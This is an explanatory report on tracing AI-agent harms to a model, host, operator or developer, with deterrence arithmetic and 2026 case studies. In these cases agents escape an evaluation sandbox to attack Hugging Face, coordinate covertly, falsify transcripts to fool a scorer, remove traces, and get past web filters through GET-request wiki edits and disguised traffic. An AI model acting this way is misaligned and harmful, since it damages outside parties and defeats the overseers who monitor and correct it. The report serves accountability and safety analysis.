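# Attributing AI-caused harm to a specific model and developer as a deterrent

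## What it means to trace AI harm to its source, and how tracing could deter

Attribution of AI harm means linking a harmful output or action to its source with a stated degree of confidence. The source can be a model, the company that trained it or the person who used it, and investigators may identify one of these without ever identifying the others. Victims want attribution so that someone can stop the harm. Governments may also want it for deterrence, because a company or criminal who expects investigators to trace the next harm may take more care or give up the attempt. However, investigators may be able to identify a source without this changing anyone's behaviour.

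In late February 2026, an account named hackerbot-claw began attacking projects on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counted at least seven target repositories, including ones from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The account submitted code changes containing hidden commands and got the projects' automated build systems to run them. It stole a credential from the project behind Trivy, a widely used security scanner, that made it possible to take over the whole repository and delete years of releases. The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", a model from the company Anthropic, and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reconstructed the attack on Datadog. The account submitted a malicious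 change at 5:26:25 a.m., the command in it ran 17 seconds later, and a second attempt followed after 18 minutes. Neither they nor Sharma named the person or group running the account.

Several parties can be involved when an AI agent causes harm. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act in computer systems over many steps. The developer is the company or group that trained the model. The host is the company that runs the model and records each call to it, and it may also be the developer. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and holds the account it uses; an operator who intends the harm is a misuser. An open-weight model needs no host, because anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it on their own machines.

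### The links between a harm and its source

To trace harm to a responsible party, an investigator may have to establish that a model carried out the harmful act, which model family it belonged to, which exact weights ran, which host served them and through which account, which operator was using the account, and which developer trained the model. Different people usually hold the evidence for these facts, and any one fact can remain unknown even when the others are established.

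It can even be unclear whether a model was involved. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the agent published an 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh's character. Days later nobody had claimed the agent, and Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it. The evidence that a machine had acted was circumstantial. Shambaugh plotted the account's GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. Even after an anonymous operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it and a 5% chance that a person had been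 posing as an agent.

The model family is easier to guess than to prove. Hackerbot-claw's profile named Claude Opus 4.5, but its operator could have typed any name there, perhaps as a false flag (evidence planted to make someone else appear responsible). Firmer evidence could come from a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's answers or weights that distinguishes it from other models. It could also come from a watermark, a statistical signal that a developer or host adds to a model's output so that a detector with the key can recognise it.

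A model family includes many sets of weights, and it matters which set caused the harm if the fault came from one update or one customer's retraining. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. An investigator who has the weights can compare them directly with others and study their history, including which earlier model they derive from. One who has only inputs and outputs may test a different model from the one that caused the harm, because hosts can update a model without notice. The paper lists reliable certification of which version ran as an unsolved problem.

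*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the gap between an agent and the account running it. A victim sees the attack traffic, which does not identify the agent's host. The host logs the input, output, time, session and account for every call, but it cannot see what the agent did in the outside world, so it does not know which session to examine. The paper proposes linking the attack to the host's log with a canary, which is distinctive content that an investigator places where the agent will read it so that the host can later find the matching session.

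Tracing harm to an account does not by itself identify the person responsible. Google's threat researchers have warned that hackers who target proprietary AI models are stealing credentials and taking over the cloud systems of the organisations they compromise, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In one intrusion that SecurityBrief described, the attacker entered a victim's cloud account through an exposed access token, switched on AI services there and requested more graphics hardware. An investigator following the host's logs would reach the victim first. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun took a simpler precaution, switching between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did.

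To trace an incident beyond the account involved, investigators use incident forensics, which means reconstructing what happened and who did it from logs, files, credentials and network traces. Even a confession needs checking, so before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

Identifying a model's weights usually identifies its developer, because most companies release models under their own names. Knowing which company hosted the model is not enough, since firms such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve models that others trained. If someone retrained an open-weight model before the harm occurred, two developers contributed to the weights, and a match to the original model does not show which of them introduced the fault.

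### Source, cause and blame

An investigator can have a likely source and still not know how much harm it did. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public records of agents reported to be OpenAI's and to have targeted the Australian government and other organisations. They found that the agents had got into staging environments, the test versions of online systems. Some of the agents' methods had also erased records or made them inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data from public information alone.

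Identifying the source of a harm also doesn't explain why it happened. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. Everyone knows which assistant did it, but the cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults, an instruction an outsider slipped into its input, an update to the model, or weak checks on the tool that carries out transactions. The firm can compare its logs and prompts but cannot inspect the inside of the model. The developer can test for poisoned training data. A regulator who has only the outputs must infer the cause from them, with much lower confidence. Some of these causes would be the developer's failure and others the firm's, so the wrong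 company could be penalised even if the model is correctly identified.

Assigning blame also requires judging what each party should have done. In a case study from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else had asked it to. What happened is clear enough, but those who might be blamed include the agent, the programmers whose framework gave it unrestricted access, and the developer whose training left it open to such a request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that attackers can design an attack to spread responsibility among these parties.

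Criminal law generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, and knowing who built a machine does not prove either. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes the case of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The company's identity was known, but prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on its part and charged the backup driver, whose attention was on a streaming device.

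### Who might be deterred, and by which links

A careless developer intends no harm but tests or releases a model without adequate precautions. It is usually a registered company with assets, so it is easy to hold accountable once someone has identified the weights. Investigators need to trace the harm to the exact weights, and the weights to the developer. They also need evidence that the developer's own choices, and not only an operator's, made the harm more likely. If the developer was running the agent itself, for example in an internal test, the host, the account and the operator all lead back to the same company, and investigators may not need to examine the weights.

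Someone who misuses a hosted model has to fear being traced from the host to their account, and from the account to their real identity. Naming the developer matters little to them. If the host can identify only the account, it can close it, but that is a mild penalty for someone who can open or steal another. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated misusers often stay with hosted models because the strongest models are there, which allows account tracing to reach them too.

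When someone misuses an open-weight model on private machines, no hosting company has a log of it. Identifying the model reveals which file the misuser downloaded, but many other people may have downloaded it too. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method, although it covers open-weight models that a company serves to customers. Investigators are left with the ordinary evidence of the attack, which can be limited. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that combined frontier models with locally run models to find flaws, write attacks and launch them without a human. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because the code contained comments in Russian, but its researchers named no group or state. Such comments narrow the range of suspects somewhat, but anyone can plant them.

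### When care pays

A developer deciding how much to spend on precautions can compare their cost with the sanctions they would help it avoid. Let S be the size of the sanction, counting fines, damages and lost business. Looking at sanctions alone, care pays when

S × [P(sanction if careless) − P(sanction if careful)] > cost of care

where P stands for probability, as the developer sees it when it makes the decision.

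Suppose a serious harm has a 10% chance of happening if the developer is careless and a 2% chance if it is careful. Suppose also that investigators trace the harm to the developer 60% of the time, and that a $50 million sanction follows whenever they do. The careless developer then faces a 6% chance of sanction (10% × 60%) and the careful one a 1.2% chance (2% × 60%). Care therefore lowers the chance of sanction by 4.8 percentage points and the expected sanction by $2.4 million (4.8% × $50 million), which is the most the threat of sanction would lead the developer to spend on care.

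If attribution succeeds only 10% of the time, the two chances fall to 1% and 0.2%, and care is worth $0.4 million. A $1 million safety programme would therefore pay for itself only under the better tracing. It would break even at an attribution rate of 25%. A larger sanction could in theory make up for weak tracing, but only up to the amount the developer can pay.

Blame that falls equally on careful and careless developers adds no incentive to be careful, because the incentive depends on the difference between their chances of being penalised. If investigators can establish only that some AI model did the harm, and the government responds by penalising the whole industry, every developer might face the same 6% chance of losing $50 million whatever it does. Each would then expect to lose $3 million, which is a reason to lobby or to leave the business, but the value of care would be $50 million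 × (6% − 6%), which is zero.

This is different from making a developer pay for every harm that investigators trace to its own model. Under that rule, care still saves the developer money because it makes the harm rarer, which is the source of the $2.4 million incentive. If investigators could also tell which developers had taken care, and courts exempted those developers from paying, the incentive would rise to $3 million. The public may not draw such distinctions well. In experiments from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they gave the AI a leading role, and they judged a developer that had ignored its evaluation results for profit much like one that had never run evaluations. Both developers were careless, so the comparison doesn't show how much credit a careful developer would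 get.

A misuser instead chooses whether to attack, weighing the gain against the penalty S times the added chance of being caught and punished. S varies widely between attackers. An indictment that would ruin a lone fraudster may mean little to an intelligence officer who never travels abroad. In formal theories of deterrence under uncertain attribution, an attacker can also exploit the suspicion that already falls on others.

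### False matches

These calculations assume that nobody pays when attribution fails. But an attribution can also seem to succeed while identifying the wrong party, and that risk grows with the number of candidates.

If a test recognises the true model 95% of the time and wrongly matches each other model 1% of the time, most of its matches can still be wrong. An investigator with no other evidence might run it on 1,000 equally likely candidates, one of which caused the harm. The test will probably match that model, but it will also match about ten of the other 999 (999 × 0.01 = 9.99). The chance that any one match is right is therefore 0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99), or about 9%. Someone told only the 95% figure would greatly overestimate how reliable a match is. A regulator who acted on a single match would usually punish the wrong developer, who could not have avoided the sanction by taking more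 care, and the developer of the model that caused the harm would escape punishment.

Investigators can make a match more reliable by using other evidence to shorten the list of candidate models before running the test. With 100 candidates left, a match is right about 49% of the time, and with ten, about 91%. Some models are easy to rule out, such as those that did not exist on the day of the attack or could not have performed it. Narrowing the search also helps identify accounts. In Chocron and colleagues' method, the investigator gives the host a narrow time window along with the canary, which reduces the number of sessions that could match by chance.

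A second test can help as much as shortening the list of candidate models. If both tests have the same error rates and make mistakes independently, a model among the original 1,000 that passes both is the right one about 90% of the time. Independence is a demanding condition, though. Two tests that both look at the style of a model's answers may both be wrong about a model that learned to imitate another.

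All of these figures also assume that the list includes the responsible model. But a developer may be running an unreleased model. If the attack came from that model, an outside investigator who compares the attack only with public models will find only false matches, however short the list.

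## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI

In July 2026 an AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally, so comparing the attack with public models would not have identified it. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence, and they connected the attack to OpenAI only when they shared information about some stolen credentials.

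### What Hugging Face knew

In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, had flagged the compromise. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, these agents had reconstructed the sequence of the attack, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity.

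None of this identified the model. Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one" (a jailbroken model is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safety rules). If the model was open-weight, there might be no company with logs to search. In fact, OpenAI was running its own model, with some safeguards switched off for a test. If investigators had asked every AI company to search its customers' accounts, OpenAI could have truthfully answered that none of its customers was responsible.

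On July 27 Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). An accompanying replay of the attack covers 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered these actions from the agents' own logs on a third party's code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Much of Hugging Face's detailed knowledge of the attack therefore came from outside both its own systems and OpenAI's.

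### From a customer's question to a match

OpenAI later published a technical report on its side of the incident. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents taking the test reached the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

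On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At that point, OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists this contact under July 16.

OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion through an investigation that began with a separate break-in. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face had ended, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on an internal server. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. These attacks had not contributed to the compromise of Hugging Face, and some of the agents were using a different unreleased model. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have discovered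 its role much later, or not at all.

Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that evening. They also found that the agents had been storing files in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems. It added that its investigation had found the hostname, or network name, of an internal OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

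OpenAI missed several chances to investigate before the agents reached Hugging Face. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym, OpenAI's own test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after agents had overloaded the server that supplied their software packages, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and reported the vulnerability to the server software's maker, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI acknowledged that its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the communication between agents.

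### What each clue proved

The matching credentials showed that whoever filled the storage account had secrets that Hugging Face's attacker had also taken. From this alone, OpenAI concluded only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. Several people can find the same leaked credential. On July 10, for example, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have copied them. OpenAI did not say whether the two matching credentials came from a public leak or from inside Hugging Face's systems. Credentials from inside would be much stronger evidence, because few other people could have obtained them.

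Unlike the credentials, the hostname pointed to a specific company, OpenAI. It belonged to an internal server whose name outsiders would have had little reason to know. But an attacker who had learned the name could have planted it to implicate OpenAI. Even a genuine trace would not show who had been using the server. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so some contact between their systems was to be expected.

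The storage account belonged to a user of the platform whose credential the agents had found in a public archive of leaked text, so on its own it would have led investigators to the wrong person. But the account turned up in both investigations, which made a connection likely, although two unrelated attackers could have found the same leaked credential.

Together, the clues make a coincidence very unlikely. Two unrelated attackers would have had to use the same stolen account and hold the same Hugging Face credentials, and one of them would have had to leave OpenAI's hostname in Hugging Face's records. The clues were not fully independent, because OpenAI found the credentials inside the storage account, where anyone who could read the account's files could have obtained them. The hostname was therefore stronger additional evidence than another credential would have been.

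An outside hacker could have left all of this evidence by breaking into OpenAI and using its server, account and credentials to attack Hugging Face. Ruling that out required records of what OpenAI's agents had done. The match on July 20 established that the companies were investigating the same incident, and the agents' transcripts then showed who had carried out the attack.

### Which model, and which agent

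OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to an internal research model, similar in scale to its released model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%, though they could not rule out a small contribution from other models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

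The 5% figure is GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the agents, not of the harm. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production worker, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The share also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used a shared message board, and 122 of them (about 10%) came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

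The distinction matters to customers, who could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part under conditions that customers did not have. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A correct match to GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore not show that the product as sold was equally dangerous.

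Even OpenAI needed time to account for all the relevant weights. On July 23 it reported that everything using the research model's family had shut down, but it later found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

The message board made it harder to divide responsibility. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found they could leave one another messages on the internal package server. In the period they studied, Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face. One posted working credentials on July 10 and found a way to extract data from the company's servers the next morning. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds more joined the attack. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers.

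In such a chain, the agent that completes a harmful act may depend on work by many others. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a credential it had found on the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Counting only final actions would attribute that breach to GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the research model had stolen the credential. Agents also gave each other orders. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work derived from that coordinator's orders.

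The names on the messages were unreliable too, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13 one agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day at least 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature tied a message to whoever had first claimed the name, but did not identify the model behind it. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

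The investigators resolved most of this confusion by matching messages on the board to the agents' transcripts. Once they had a nearly complete set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and they found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout. Someone with only the messages could not have verified the names.

### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

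Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published their findings on August 26. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI also provided 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of which were fragments of files. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They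 concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board.

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. The parties agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test itself. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat and whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. It therefore left out much of what a court or regulator would need to judge whether OpenAI had been careless. The missed warnings in May, June and early July are public because OpenAI chose to describe them.

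OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report to the company, and withheld some context on how the research model was trained and used. A commenter on the Alignment Forum suspected OpenAI of covering up as much as it could, especially about the internal model. That suspicion isn't evidence of a cover-up, but outsiders cannot see what OpenAI removed.

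The investigators also depended on OpenAI for help reading the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues caught some of its mistakes, including an early failure to count a large amount of data, and reported that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. This weakens their broad judgements about motives and concealment more than their findings about who wrote a particular message, which they could check directly.

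The investigators also recognised that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that this concern had influenced their judgement while they drafted and redacted the report, but they stood by their conclusions. Sanctions pose a similar problem. OpenAI's call about the stolen credentials led directly to the match, and a developer that expected a heavy penalty might hesitate to make such a call. Heavier penalties could therefore make attribution less likely, even though they depend on it to deter.

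### Does the suspect hold the record?

OpenAI held the records that connected actions to models and showed what the agents were reasoning about, and it decided which of these records outsiders saw. For the period between June 26 and July 6, the investigators received a single transcript and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps. They could not have produced their 95% and 5% estimates without the company's cooperation.

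But Hugging Face had much of the evidence about what the agents did, in its own logs and the ones it recovered from the third-party sandbox. Its defences had rejected some of the agents' requests on July 10 as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the police, and perhaps one of them could eventually have traced the hostname to OpenAI without the call on July 20. They would still have needed OpenAI's help to establish that its agents were responsible, and not an intruder on its network.

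Some evidence was also public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September by a group of outside researchers, relied on public information and described behaviour not previously reported. It found, among other things, that agents had ignored a warning from Hugging Face, tried to remove traces of their work and searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their test. The group already knew that OpenAI was responsible, so its work shows that public traces can add detail after attribution, but not that they would have identified OpenAI in the first place.

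Public evidence can also disappear quickly. *public evidence of the openai huggingface ai attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that AI companies had removed traces of such attacks from the internet before the public learned of them. OpenAI says it copied the files in the Organization 1 account and then removed the public versions. That was a reasonable precaution with stolen credentials and attack code, but it left OpenAI in control of evidence that anyone could previously have examined. *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack* reports that copies of some of the malicious files survived by chance in a public repository that had captured them automatically. It describes its conclusions about the agents' motives and about attribution as less well supported than its technical findings.

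A suspected company's records can also be wrong even when the company is honest. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to falsify what it would see. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every case they found was a small, obvious test with the agent's preparations visible in the transcripts, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

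Agents could also have altered the message board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages but could not rule it out. Hugging Face's records were also valuable for this reason, because the two companies had kept separate records that could be checked against each other.

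### What different levels of access allow

Without access to the model, Hugging Face still worked out when the attacker had entered, which systems and credentials were involved, and that AI agents were carrying out the attack. It could not identify the model by comparing the agents' behaviour with that of known models, because outsiders could not query the research model. The hostname could be used to trace the developer without recognising the model.

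The METR and Redwood investigators had transcripts and logs but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. These records let them attribute actions to particular agents and compare what the agents did with the reasons they gave. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI instead emphasised the agents' search for solutions to the test. Both explanations involve cheating, but they suggest different fixes, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that was looking for weaknesses in the scoring. This difference shows why it is useful for people outside the developer to read the transcripts.

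The investigators had only partial access, so they could not run experiments on the research model. For example, they could not put it in the same situation without the message board to see whether it would still attack Hugging Face. They could only infer the board's influence from what the agents wrote and did.

With full access, investigators would have the weights, the training records and the ability to run the model again. OpenAI searched its training records for causes and found that unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The test also contributed. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that impossible tasks led many agents to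 look for ways around the rules, but it doesn't show how often the same model would attack outsiders in other settings.

OpenAI stopped running the research model on July 25, before the outside investigators arrived, and told them that it was unavailable even to its own researchers. The shutdown reduced the danger but also suspended the most direct way to study the cause, which was to run experiments on the model. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so investigators could still run those experiments if the company gave them access or a court or regulator ordered it to.

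## How outsiders traced agents on a German wiki and RubyGems to OpenAI

In September 2026 a small group of researchers traced two other sets of agents to OpenAI using only what the agents had left on public websites, whereas in the Hugging Face case two companies had matched their private records. One set of agents had turned DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, into a message board. The other had flooded RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download Ruby code packages. OpenAI confirmed both attributions within days of their publication, more than three months after the activity began.

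### How the researchers found the wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues looked for traces of other AI agents on the internet, as they describe in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). Sydney Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit.

The agents the researchers eventually found were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. Willison (2026) explained in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that OpenAI seems to have enforced this mainly by allowing only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages and which normally change nothing. Some old wiki software ignores this convention, so an agent can edit a page just by requesting the right web address. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of software might have this weakness. Its answers included early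 wikis and, when they asked for examples, UseModWiki. DseWiki appears to run a version of it.

DseWiki is 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents first managed to write to it on May 24, and a moderator noticed and began cleaning up on June 2. Activity jumped on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. The researchers used the wiki's edit history to recover pages that the moderator had deleted. They counted about 18,000 posts, roughly 17,000 of them on DseWiki and the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. Most posts were meant to help other agents with a timed test that required them to look up facts online over several rounds, usually five.

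### What the traces on the wiki proved

The agents posted under more than 3,700 names. About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a link to OpenAI, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. As with hackerbot-claw's profile, anyone could have made up these names, so they are the easiest of the clues to forge. A name given in good faith can also mislead, because an agent that a customer built on an OpenAI model might call itself an OpenAI agent, and so might another company's model trained on OpenAI's outputs. A name is therefore some evidence of who developed the model and weaker evidence of who ran the agent.

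The setting makes a hoax less likely, though. Someone who wanted to frame OpenAI would have had little reason to use a wiki that almost nobody read and then wait months for someone to notice.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies, and a forger could rent a server there cheaply. The addresses also show only where the agents' web traffic came from, and the model could have been running on another company's computers. Microsoft could presumably have looked up which customer was using the addresses, but the researchers could not.

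The posts suggested that a developer was training or testing a model, since few others would set thousands of timed questions for agents to answer. Rival developers run similar tests, so this did not single out OpenAI. A forger could also have used agents to generate the 18,000 posts, though nobody would write that many by hand as a hoax.

Some posts contained details that only the agents' operator could check. In one, an agent explained how to get around the filter on its web traffic by disguising a forbidden request as a visit to Azure's storage service, which the filter allowed. Only OpenAI could check whether its filter had that gap, so the post was much more informative to the company than to outsiders.

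The strongest evidence came from the wiki's public record of the internet addresses of everyone who views it. On June 21, the record began to show human-like browsing from addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, and on June 26 it showed visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. The agents had been editing on most days until June 21, but they stopped abruptly on June 22 and returned only on July 1 and 2.

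These visits are much harder to forge than a name, because a forger would have needed control of computers on OpenAI's network. OpenAI employees may have come to look at someone else's agents that were using their company's name, but they could not have switched those agents off. If the agents had been someone else's and equally likely to stop on any day in a two-month period, the chance that they would stop on the day of the first visit or the day after would be about 3% (2/60). This is only a rough guide, because the moderator's deletions or the end of a test could also have stopped them. Still, the visits and the stop together point to OpenAI as the operator, though they don't show which model it was running.

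Few websites publish their visitors' addresses, so outside researchers will rarely have this kind of evidence. A site's owner can usually check the addresses, but will do so only if they suspect the visits matter.

### RubyGems in May and in September

The first packages appeared on RubyGems on May 5, and on May 11 and 12 agents submitted more than 2,000. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days, and a member of its security team called the incident a "major malicious attack". Many of the packages exploited RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby code, to fetch pages from UK local authorities' websites.

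Security companies named this the GemStuffer campaign but could not work out its purpose, because the pages were already public. The website Security Careers Help treated it as a technique that adversaries would use against other registries. Two months later, investigators still had not publicly identified a culprit. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists a package called "oaifetchgemugkejy" as malicious from July 7, based on a record from the security firm ReversingLabs. The entry does not mention OpenAI or any other source for the package.

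A criminal has little reason to go to such lengths for public documents, but an agent with a research task and no web access does. According to *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI later told the Wall Street Journal that the agents had used RubyGems as a makeshift browser because they weren't supposed to have web access. This would have been hard to guess in May, because nobody outside the AI companies had yet seen a large group of agents behave this way.

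The wiki report of September 4 gave people an example to compare other cases with. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. A week after the wiki report, three of its four authors published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), which attributed the attack to OpenAI agents based on three clues.

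Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which classified them as 100% AI-generated. They took this as evidence of a swarm of agents, though not of OpenAI's involvement. Even the inference to a swarm may be too strong, because a person could have used a simple script to upload packages that a model had written. By 2026 both ordinary programmers and criminals were using AI to write code, so even a correct result from the detector would leave an enormous number of suspects and would not identify a particular model, host, operator or developer.

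Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. Fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and another listed a Gmail address beginning with "openai". These details were as easy to fake as the names on the wiki. "oai" is also more ambiguous than "OpenAIResearcher", although the Gmail address suggests that it stood for OpenAI. The dates are slight evidence against a false flag, because the first package with "oai" in its name appeared on May 8, two months before the Hugging Face attack. The name was therefore not chosen to exploit the suspicion that fell on OpenAI after the attack.

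The packages also resembled the work of the wiki agents. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, reported that 1,397 of them mentioned r.jina.ai, a service that converts web pages into text for language models. The wiki agents had used this service heavily, and the two groups of agents had also accessed 49 of the same files. This overlap seems to come from later uploads, such as 83 packages that agents added on June 18, because Kitts and colleagues wrote that the May agents accessed different files. The case for linking the main attack in May to the wiki agents therefore rests on similar methods and similar kinds of document, not identical requests.

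Nobody could have copied this pattern from DseWiki in early May, because the agents had not yet written there. By June 18 a forger could have found and read the wiki's pages. A greater risk is that someone else's agents would leave the same traces by accident. Anyone can use r.jina.ai, and if two companies tested their models on the same questions, their agents might well look up the same files. The resemblance suggests either one operator or two using the same test.

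Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found this resemblance more convincing than the names or the AI-written code. By then OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, and the RubyGems attribution relied heavily on that confirmation. If the researchers had been wrong about the wiki and OpenAI had said nothing, the same resemblance would have led them to blame the wrong company for the RubyGems attack as well.

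### Would the case have held without the names?

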